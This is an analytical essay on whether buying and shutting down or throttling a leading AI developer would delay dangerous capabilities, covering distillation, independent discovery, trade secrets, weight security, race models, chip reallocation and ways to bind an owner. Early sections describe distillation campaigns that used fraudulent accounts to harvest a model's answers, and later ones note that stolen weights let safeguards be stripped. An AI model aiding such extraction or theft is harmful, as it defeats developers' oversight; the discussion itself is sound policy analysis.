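Selling access to a model lets others copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. This passes on some of the strong model's skill without revealing its weights or how it was trained. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further.

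Companies do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company uses the findings to argue for chip export controls that it already supported.

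Closing the developer's service to the public would end this channel immediately. Competitors would keep the answers they had already collected but could get no new ones. If the developer were throttled but kept selling its models, the channel would stay open, although competitors could learn from it only what those models could do.

They could also switch to another company's models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching to OpenAI's or Google's models might take longer because each company has its own defences, but there would still be strong models to learn from if Anthropic closed.

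It is uncertain how much this would slow the followers. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 and missed the date. An unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two.

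A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several reasons. In the view of the newsletter Interconnects, distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship from July 2026. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the leaders with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less, which was roughly how much less many Chinese developers had.

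Distillation also mainly helps developers catch up, because a model trained on another model's answers has nothing left to copy once it is equally capable. Ending distillation would therefore delay free, downloadable models with a dangerous capability more than it would delay the first developer to reach that capability.

### The same discoveries at two companies

Leakage matters less if competitors find the same things on their own. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at the same results three times.

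The first was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In early December they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

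If someone had bought and closed either company in September, the other would probably still have refuted the hypothesis by the end of October. Perfect secrecy at the closed company would have made no difference, since the other company didn't need its secrets.

The discoveries may have been less independent than their dates suggest. A company with a finished proof has good reason to publish quickly when a competitor publishes one, so two proofs released on the same day may have been found at different times. By November, each company also knew that AI could settle a major question about the difficulty of computation, which gave it a reason to try others. The 16 October date is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic's model had produced the core idea ten days before OpenAI released anything. Even so, the two companies draw on the same research, hire from the same small group of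 people and train their models in similar ways.

The cryptography results are closest to a dangerous capability, and neither company had published a method the other could copy. Both are still withholding their methods and haven't named the affected algorithms. They had good reason to announce the results, because doing so encourages people to move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. But everyone with a strong model now knows that the older systems have weaknesses to look for.

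Mathematics may be unusually prone to this kind of coincidence. A computer can check a proof, so a company can set thousands of AI agents to work and know at once when one succeeds. A better way of training large models is harder to find by search, because testing it properly may take an expensive training run. Two companies might therefore discover the same method further apart in time. The three results also involved only the two leading stand-alone developers, so we can't tell from them how long a third would have taken if a buyer had closed both.

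### What the law protects

American law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise of confidentiality, and a thief can go to prison. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with companies in China.

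Trade secret law allows anyone to discover a secret independently, or to work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. If Anthropic had kept its 3-SAT algorithm secret, it could not have stopped OpenAI from using OpenAI's own. Departing researchers may use their general skills in a new job. Some American courts will stop a person from taking a job in which they would inevitably draw on a former employer's secrets, but California's won't.

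Shelving a developer's research doesn't end its trade secret protection. American courts once tended to protect only secrets that a business was using, but modern statutes also cover information with potential value, which can include the results of failed experiments. The owner still has to take precautions to keep the information secret. A charity that closed a developer and left its research records on a poorly secured server might lose both the records and its trade secret rights.

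This law is harder to apply to distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, so a company that uses the answers this way may be breaking a contract. But AsiaOne notes that distillation is not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique when American officials complained in July 2026.

Patents are stronger in one respect because they also bind people who make the same invention independently. In the United States, an owner can enforce a patent without using it. In *Continental Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an order barring a company from infringing a competitor's unused patent on a paper-bag machine. A buyer could therefore collect important AI patents and refuse to license them. Large technology companies rarely try this with each other, partly because the target would countersue over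 its own patents, but a charity that sold no products would not face that risk.

An unused patent would probably stop very little. American courts used to order infringers to stop almost automatically, but since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), an owner who doesn't use the invention often gets only money. An American patent also doesn't cover training done in China, and many countries can force the owner of an unused patent to license it. Even within the United States, the owner may be unable to tell which methods a competitor uses in its data centres.

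Patenting a secret method would also spread it, because the patent office publishes a description that other specialists can follow. Google has held a US patent on the transformer since 2019, but the whole industry still uses transformers.

### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a shelved model's weights gets the finished model without having to do the research and training. The file is small enough to carry. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, as is common, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

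Closing the developer could make theft easier. The company would lose its income and probably most of its security staff. Its storage systems would still need regular updates, and attackers can now exploit old flaws cheaply. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Disconnecting the storage from the internet would help, but someone would still need to control access to the building.

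The buyer would also have to find every copy of the developer's models. Developers keep backups, and Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. The buyer would not directly control any copy left on a partner's servers, and one of those partners, Google, is also a competitor.

A leak of a model's weights would be permanent, because the owner couldn't withdraw the copies. AISI points out that people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. The danger would be greatest in the first year or so, before open-weight models caught up. It would also be greater if the developer had never released the model.

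If no court or regulator required the buyer to keep copies of the model as evidence, the buyer could remove the risk of theft by erasing them all. The buyer could then no longer use the model for safety research or to help defenders prepare for similar models elsewhere. A buyer who mainly wants delay would probably accept that loss, because storing a dangerous model indefinitely means trusting everyone who ever guards it.

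### The best case for containment

Containment would work best for a method that only one developer had found, a few dozen people understood, and nobody had published or announced. If the developer had never released a model trained with it, competitors would have no outputs to learn from and no reason to think the method existed. The buyer would close the company before any release, secure the records and weights, and pay the people who knew the method to stay, so that competitors would have to discover it independently.

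Something like this happened with public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical system in 1973, and GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. But Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, working in the United States, found essentially the same system in 1977, so GCHQ's secrecy kept the idea from the public for about four years.

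A four-year delay would be a remarkable success for someone buying an AI developer, but the conditions would be hard to repeat. Few people were working on such cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas several AI companies now spend billions of dollars looking for better training methods. The buyer would also have to know that the secret method existed, choose the right company and complete a months-long purchase without the news getting out.

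The developer may also have no single secret to contain. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's strength to good execution in familiar areas, including data, algorithms and model design. If a dangerous capability comes from doing more of what several developers already do, keeping one developer's methods secret would delay it very little.

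## Would other developers fill the gap?

Other developers would fill the gap quickly. In early 2026 the leading ones were about two months apart, so shutting down the leader would have delayed a dangerous capability by roughly two months at most. If the leader's chips and customers then went to its nearest competitor, the delay could disappear, or the capability could even arrive sooner. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on whether the buyer keeps the chips away from competitors.

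### A race between three developers

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are on course to reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 15 months. If someone buys A and shuts it down today, and nothing else changes, B reaches the capability first, in month 14, so the purchase delays it by two months.

But B will probably pick up some of A's staff, chips, customers and investors. If that makes B work 10% faster from now on, it needs 14 ÷ 1.1 = 12.7 months, and the delay shrinks to about three weeks. If B works 16.7% faster, it arrives in month 12 and the delay is gone. In general, if A would take *a* months, B would take *b*, and the purchase speeds B up by a share *g*, then

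delay = *b* ÷ (1 + *g*) − *a*

and the delay disappears when *g* = *b* ÷ *a* − 1.

The buyer could close more than one developer. Suppose a fourth developer, D, would arrive in month 20.

| Developers closed | Next to arrive | Delay if nobody speeds up | Delay if the next works 10% faster | Speed-up that removes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, month 14 | 2.0 months | 0.7 months | 16.7% |
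| A and B | C, month 15 | 3.0 months | 1.6 months | 25% |
| A, B and C | D, month 20 | 8.0 months | 6.2 months | 66.7% |

Closing B as well as A gains little, because C is right behind. Most of the benefit comes from also closing C, because the only developer left, D, is far behind. But closing all three also frees their chips and staff, so D would probably speed up by much more than 10%.

A late purchase is also harder for competitors to undo. If the buyer closes A when A is six months from the capability and B is eight months away, B has to work 33% faster to cancel the delay. If they are 24 and 26 months away, 8.3% is enough, because B has longer to benefit from what it gained from A's closure. But a purchase takes months to complete, and a buyer who waits might find that A already has the capability.

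Buying the wrong company is worse than buying nothing. If the buyer closes B by mistake and A works 10% faster as a result, the capability arrives in month 10.9, more than a month early. A buyer who couldn't tell A from B and chose at random would, on average, bring the capability forward by a few days.

### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale to compare models released at different times. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company stays ahead for longer than that when it replaces its own leading model.

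Epoch AI's scores also give a rough idea of what a purchase would have achieved in the past. In December 2025, OpenAI became the first developer to release a model that scored about 155.

| Developer | Model | Score | Released | Weeks after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 11 December 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 5 February 2026 | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 19 February 2026 | 10 |
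| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 8 April 2026 | 17 |

If OpenAI had not existed and the others had kept to the same dates, a model this capable would have arrived eight weeks later. Without Anthropic as well, it would have arrived ten weeks later, and without any of the top three, about four months later. The scores have margins of error of several points, so any of these gaps could be off by a month or more, but a later comparison shows a similar gap. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within a third of a point of it less than seven weeks later.

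The gap at the top was no wider in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index. That is a lead of about a month, since the average four-month lag of open-weight models amounts to 8 points, according to Epoch AI. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had GPT-6 Astra sharing first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November both companies released new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described as the top of the index.

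Other tests disagree about who is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is third with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A three-point lead is not large, since OpenAI had just gained five points with one new model. Google improved even faster. On 27 October its best model scored 50, eight points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and three weeks later Google was five points behind a much stronger leader. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chip design.

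A buyer in December 2026 would therefore be choosing almost at random between Anthropic and OpenAI. The right choice also depends on which capability the buyer fears. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A buyer worried about AI that breaks into computer systems might have done better to buy Anthropic.

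Published tests can make weaker developers look closer to the leaders than they are. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that most of it relied on private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Leads among the top three developers are probably less distorted, but these scores also leave out unreleased models.

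### Where the chips would go

If a developer were shut down, competitors could use its compute sooner than anything else it left behind. Anthropic rents most of its chips, and if a buyer gave them up, their owners would rent them to someone else. Google, one of those owners, could also use the chips to train its own models. If Google didn't want them, others would, since demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June.

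How much this matters depends on what happens to the customers, because serving them also takes chips. In another invented example with the same three arrival dates, five developers have equal numbers of chips and customers, and each uses half its chips for research. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the chips available, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. Someone then closes developer A.

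| What happens to A's chips and customers | B's research chips | B arrives | Effect of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four share both | 25% more | Month 12.5 | 0.5 months later |
| B gets both | Twice as many | Month 9.9 | 2.1 months sooner |
| The buyer keeps the chips idle, and the customers stop using AI | No change | Month 14 | 2.0 months later |
| The buyer keeps the chips idle, and the other four share the customers | 25% fewer | Month 16.2 | 4.2 months later |

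In the last row, B has to serve 25% more customers with the chips it already has, so it moves some chips away from research. Keeping A's chips idle is therefore surprisingly effective, because it slows B's research too. The effect would be smaller in practice, since B could raise its prices or turn customers away instead, and the extra revenue would eventually pay for more chips. Even so, a buyer who closed a developer and let others have its chips would give up most of what the purchase was meant to achieve.

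Keeping Anthropic's chips idle would cost $70.7 billion in the first year, the amount due under its existing contracts. That is about 2.5% of the $2.8 trillion purchase price. The contracts run for years, so a buyer who wanted only a short delay would want to end them early or sell the capacity for later years. The suppliers might also object, or have a contractual right to take back unused capacity.

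Renting the chips to hospitals or weather forecasters, provided they didn't train frontier models, would recover some of the cost. But it would partly defeat the purpose, because a forecaster that moved to Anthropic's chips would free up the ones it had been renting elsewhere, and an AI developer could then rent those.

Idle chips also matter less every year, because the industry keeps adding more. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. If the buyer idled a fifth of the world's AI chips today, those chips might be only a tenth of the total in two years, and the rent paid on them would help pay for the new ones. Harstad's coal plan has the same weakness.

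Throttling would avoid much of this problem. A developer that kept selling its existing models would keep its customers and still need its chips to serve them. Competitors would gain neither until customers began to leave for better models. Revenue from sales would also help the buyer pay for the chips.

### Where the customers and money would go

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that business moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion would rise by about two-thirds. OpenAI was losing $13.5 billion a quarter and struggling to complete a funding round. Closing Anthropic might therefore rescue its nearest competitor just when that competitor would otherwise have had to slow down.

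The purchase price would also help competitors, both through Google's share of it and through the other shareholders, who would have large sums to reinvest. Many of them bought Anthropic shares because they wanted to own part of an AI developer. If 5% of the $2.8 trillion went into other AI developers, those developers would get $140 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised in total before listing its shares.

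Staff would also leave, and some would start their own companies, though the buyer could pay many of them to stop. Competitors would also lose the chance to learn from the leader's new models, but this would barely slow the competitor about to take the lead.

Killer acquisitions seem to slow the drug industry. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that undoing their effect would raise the industry's rate of project development by more than 4%. Closing an AI developer might slow its industry less, because competitors can take over more of what it leaves behind. An unfinished drug has no customers for a rival to take over, and its laboratory results are of little use to a company testing a different molecule. A rival AI developer could serve a closed developer's customers within days and use its chips within weeks.

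### Would new companies appear?

Buying companies can encourage people to start others in the hope of a buyout. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen 1988), whose model the drug study cites, showed that even building spare capacity to deter newcomers can backfire, because a newcomer can threaten to keep prices low until someone buys it out. Entering a market to be bought out can be less attractive when there are several existing companies or several possible newcomers. This is probably partly because each existing company would rather another paid for the buyout, and buying out one newcomer doesn't remove the others.

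A charity that feared AI would be an attractive target for founders who start AI companies in order to sell them. It would be known to have money and to care a great deal about stopping the leading developers, so founders wouldn't have to guess which company would pay.

Other economists think purchases deter newcomers. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales proposed an explanation for digital platforms, where switching is a nuisance. If users expect a giant to buy a start-up and add its best features to a product they already have, they may not bother to try the start-up. It then attracts few users and is worth less to investors, which creates a "kill zone" around the giant's business where new companies aren't worth funding. The three economists examined nine purchases by Google and Facebook of at least $500 million each. Over the next three years, investment in start-ups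 that competed with the acquired companies fell by 46%, according to Quartz, although the economists called their results only suggestive.

*Killers on the road of emerging start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale by comparing product markets in which one of six technology giants had bought a company with similar markets in which none had. Within five years of the first purchase, the rate at which new companies appeared had fallen by more than 20% relative to the comparison markets, in both the United States and the European Union. Venture capital investment in the EU fell by 56% relative to the comparison markets over the same period.

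These results are weaker than they appear because the American markets that the giants entered had been unusually active beforehand. Much of the fall was a loss of that advantage, which might have happened anyway as the markets matured. Koski and colleagues matched markets by recent growth and industry to reduce this problem. They also suggest that investment may instead have fallen because investors decided that the best target in the market was gone.

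*The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) found the opposite. The study looked at 2,023 American start-ups bought between 2014 and 2016, and used companies' business descriptions to find others doing similar work. After a purchase, average venture capital investment in similar companies tripled compared with areas where no purchase had happened. Purchases by the technology giants had about the same effect as purchases by other companies. Jin and colleagues think investors take a purchase as a sign that a business area is promising. They also cite Luise Eisfeld's estimate that banning purchases of start-ups would reduce entry into the market for business software by 8% to 20%.

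The two studies measure different things, and timing may explain part of the disagreement. Koski and colleagues mention earlier research in which investment rose after a giant's purchase but returned to normal within a few quarters, while the declines they found took years to build up. In the EU, entry and investment did not become significantly lower than in the comparison markets until the sixth year. A buyer trying to gain a few months would therefore see any rush of investment long before a kill zone appeared.

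A charity that bought and closed AI developers probably wouldn't create a kill zone, where start-ups stay out of a market for fear of a dominant firm, because it wouldn't remain there to compete with them. Closing a developer would also leave more customers looking for a supplier. *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones* (Teh, Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a market in which a dominant firm's purchases deter some start-ups but give those it is likely to buy a stronger reason to enter. If the buyer were a charity, the deterrent would mostly disappear, but start-ups could still enter in the hope of being bought.

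New companies would catch up too slowly to shorten a brief delay. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had more money than almost any other start-up. In July 2025, its Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index, twelve weeks after o3 came out. So xAI needed about two years to get within three months of the leader. Existing competitors would fill the gap first, and newcomers would matter mainly to a buyer hoping to slow the field for several years.

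### What if the top three had closed in 2023?

In December 2023, people worried about AI argued online about whether closing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would achieve anything. One participant thought it could delay AGI by decades. The participant argued that the founders had believed in AGI when most researchers considered it disreputable and investors had little interest in it. In this participant's view, other companies had money and talented staff but no serious plan, and would mostly build bigger language models, which the participant considered fairly safe. Former employees might start companies, but they would be scattered, many would lack the skills to lead, and investors might have lost interest. The participant compared closing the three developers to a country ending the Manhattan Project before anyone else realised an atomic bomb was possible, in which case the idea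 might not come up again for a long time.

Others replied that inventions rarely depend on a few people. Several inventors were working on the telephone, and Alexander Graham Bell happened to reach the patent office first. AI had advanced because chips became cheap and powerful enough, so somebody would always use them. Meta and the start-up Inflection were already spending heavily, and unpaid volunteers had copied the leaders' models. Every government would also learn that the technology was powerful if three companies were closed because their work was too dangerous. On this view, stopping AI would require restricting the supply of chips, and the first participant agreed that this would be more reliable.

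By March 2026, the evidence supported the sceptics' view that other companies could catch up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared developers using chess-style ratings based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and xAI's had 1,495, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. Alibaba's had 1,449 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. With a 79-point gap, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Popularity tests like this make models look closer than harder tests do, but neither xAI nor DeepSeek had released a leading model in 2023.

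Building bigger language models also turned out to be unsafe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release.

The first participant was right about some things. Inflection lost nearly all its staff to Microsoft three months after the debate. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had the strongest models. The companies that caught up could learn from the leaders' published research, products and models' answers. If the three had closed in 2023, their competitors would have had to work out much more themselves, so the delay might well have been longer than the four months that separated OpenAI from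 Meta in 2026.

The lead was also much longer then. OpenAI had been ahead with GPT-4 for nine months by the time of the debate. A buyer who had bought and closed the company just before GPT-4 came out might have delayed a model of that level by up to a year, and would have paid about $29 billion instead of well over $1 trillion. Hardly anyone thought GPT-4 was dangerous enough to justify that, so the best time to buy a developer may be before most people see a reason to do it.

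### Who would lead next?

A purchase also changes who reaches the capability first. Grace describes the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that efforts to slow AI mainly discourage the most careful companies, so reckless ones get there first. Alexander also worried that if campaigners slowed American developers, foreign developers might decide how the technology was used.

Other developers filling the gap is a bigger problem for a purchase than for a public campaign, because owners have to agree to sell. Anthropic's trustees and founders would probably sell only if they were convinced that AI development was too dangerous to continue. Owners who don't believe this would keep racing. The companies willing to sell are therefore likely to be the ones a safety-minded buyer would most want to stay in the lead.

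Suppose A has a 10% chance of causing a disaster when it reaches the capability, and B, which is less careful, has a 15% chance. If closing A gains two months, it makes the world safer only if people use those months to cut B's risk by more than a third. They might manage this if a safety method was nearly ready or a law was about to take effect. Two extra months of ordinary work are much less likely to be enough.

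If all three leading developers were closed, the most capable AI in the world might be an open-weight model that anyone could download, so nobody could shut it down or withdraw it. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. Without the top three developers, it would have been at or near the top.

### Do fewer rivals mean more caution?

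One argument for a purchase is that it might make the remaining developers more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford, models how competition affects caution. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster equals its level of caution.

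Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and gets nothing if another team wins. The leader's level of caution can then equal its lead in skill, Δ, but go no higher, because the runner-up could overtake it by being less careful. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ. If the teams dislike each other less, they mind losing to a successful rival less, so the runner-up has less reason to take risks and the leader can be more careful.

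Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, because more teams usually means a smaller lead for the front-runner. But under their formula, the effect of a purchase depends on which team the buyer removes. If five teams' skills are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighboring teams is one-sixth.

| Teams in the race | Leader's average lead | Chance of disaster |
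|---|---|---|
| All five | 1/6 | 83% |
| Without the leader | 1/6 | 83% |
| Without the runner-up | 1/3 | 67% |
| Without the two closest to the leader | 1/2 | 50% |

These percentages come from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. On average, closing the leader makes the race no safer, because the new leader has a competitor just as close behind, while closing the runner-up doubles the lead and lets the leader be more careful. A buyer therefore has to choose between closing the leader to gain delay and closing its nearest competitor to gain caution. In the example with A, B and C, closing A leaves B only one month ahead of C, while closing B puts A three months ahead but doesn't delay the capability.

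OpenAI's behaviour with GPT-4 fits the model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when no competitor was close, and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. A company seven weeks ahead could not do that without losing its lead. But a longer lead only allows caution, and a leader could just as well use it to earn more money, or to train the next model sooner with the chips and customers left behind by its shut-down competitor.

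The model also suggests that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. AI developers have a good idea of how close theirs are, because several organisations publish a new ranking within days of each major release. If a buyer closed OpenAI, Anthropic would soon see the size of its lead over Google, which was only five points in November 2026.

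## Would the new owner keep holding the developer back?

An owner free to restart the developer would probably do so once competitors had passed the capability it was holding back. AI companies' promises of restraint have not lasted long. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally after less than two and a half years. A buyer could bind itself more firmly by erasing the weights or giving an outsider a veto over any restart. But to delay a single capability, it would only have to hold the developer back for as long as the developer's lead over competitors, which was about two months in early 2026.

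### How long the owner would have to wait

Suppose again that developer A would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and developer B in month 14. If the owner stops all of A's work for two months and then restarts it, A also reaches the capability in month 14. As long as the pause doesn't help B, it delays the capability as much as closing A permanently would.

The problem is delaying later capabilities. Once A restarts, it is level with B, so neither has a lead that would let it slow down to take precautions, and the two together will probably reach the next capability sooner than B would alone. An owner who wants to delay that capability too has to keep holding A back, even as the reasons to restart it grow.

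Competitors' progress can make a shelved model more valuable at first. Google's unreleased chatbots were worth more to it after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted one. The shelved model's value falls once competitors have better models. The best open-weight models match public closed models from three to eight months earlier, so within about a year anyone could probably download something as good as the stored weights.

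A developer's ability to restart depends on its staff, chips and research records. Closing the developer destroys much of that ability, but an owner who only throttled OpenAI would preserve it and could return the company to full speed within days. The owner would be under pressure to do so, because the company would keep losing money and customers while it was throttled.

The owner might also restart for safety reasons. Once B has the capability, holding A back no longer prevents the capability from existing, and the owner may think A would be a more careful leader than B. Anthropic reasoned similarly about itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitments, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the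 pace. The argument may well be right, but an owner who accepts it can justify a restart at almost any time, because some competitor will always look less careful.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose shares in a developer that is being held back are worth $50 each and would be worth $100 at full speed. A bidder who plans to return it to full speed offers $75 a share. Many small shareholders might prefer restraint, but none holds enough shares to decide the outcome, so nearly all sell. Directors who see such a bid coming return the developer to full speed themselves to keep control.

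A charity that owned every share would be safe from this kind of bid. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies' structures restrain ordinary shareholders when the stronger pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own shares and whom the company can't do without. The chapter suggests that employees and Microsoft together overpowered OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

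An owner who wanted to hold a developer back could pay its staff in cash, so that none of them would get rich if work restarted. The chapter also discusses the alternative of tying share awards to safety results, but describes two weaknesses. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains great influence over everyone's pay. Awards also usually depend on about three years of results, and some dangers may take longer to appear.

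### What could bind each buyer

A philanthropist could put the developer into a charitable trust whose stated purpose was to keep it from advancing. If the trustees ignored that purpose, the state attorney general could sue them. But courts can change a charity's purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impractical, and the trustees might ask for this as soon as competitors passed the shelved model.

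If the new owner were a private foundation, American tax law would make it easier to close the developer than to keep it running and hold it back. A private foundation and its insiders generally may not together own more than 20% of a business. A foundation that breaks this rule owes a tax of 10% of the excess holding's value, and 200% if it still doesn't sell. A company that had stopped trading would probably not count as a business, so the limit would not apply to it.

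The philanthropist would also have to choose who could enforce the trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable. A better enforcer would be an independent body with no financial interest in AI and a golden share that let it veto new training runs.

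A rival developer could make the company it bought a public benefit corporation, but that would barely constrain the rival. Courts rarely second-guess how the directors of such a company balance safety against profit. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and a rival that had bought every share would be the only shareholder. Since 2020, a simple majority of votes has been enough to give up the status. Anthropic and OpenAI are still racing to develop more capable AI, even though both are public benefit corporations.

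Several developers buying together could sign a contract with penalties for restarting. The penalty has to be large enough that cheating doesn't pay:

penalty ≥ *G* ÷ *q*

where *G* is what a developer would gain by restarting and *q* is the chance that the others would catch it. If a restart would earn $50 billion and the chance of discovery is one in two, the penalty must be at least $100 billion. American courts usually refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to cover, and they wouldn't enforce the contract at all if it broke competition law.

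A lender could achieve something similar. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes a proposal for cheap debt that turns into shares if a company abandons its social mission. Suppose a philanthropist lent a developer $20 billion at no interest, on terms that turned the loan into a 10% stake if the developer trained beyond an agreed limit. The other owners would then lose a tenth of the company if the developer broke the limit. However, few investors will accept low returns for a social purpose, according to the chapter.

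A government could bind itself by statute. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that normally takes both houses and the president, whereas a president can withdraw an executive order alone. A foreign competitor's progress would put the most pressure on such a law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by Axios, that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

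All four buyers could bind themselves by destroying what they would need for a restart. An owner that erased the weights and research records and let the staff go would have to build a new developer to resume the work. It would face the same obstacle even if it had a good reason to restart, for example if researchers found a reliable way to make such models safe.

### Limits an owner could set

An owner who wants to hold a developer back has to decide what to limit, and then check that the staff obey. The owner could limit the compute used in each training run. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI models. Training compute is fairly easy to measure. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time, takes about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An owner could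 check the amount used against the data centre's electricity use and job records.

But a cap at that level would have stopped very little in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each. California's AI safety law uses the same number to define a frontier model. Epoch AI notes that the ability gained from a given amount of compute also depends on the kind of training, and that training a model to reason probably adds more than other kinds.

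Staff could get round a compute cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, training on a stronger model's answers, or using the saved compute to search for better methods. Aguirre's limit on running models would help restrict that search, because AI agents now do much of it. The owner would also have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve, by two-thirds a year if the compute needed for a given ability falls that fast.

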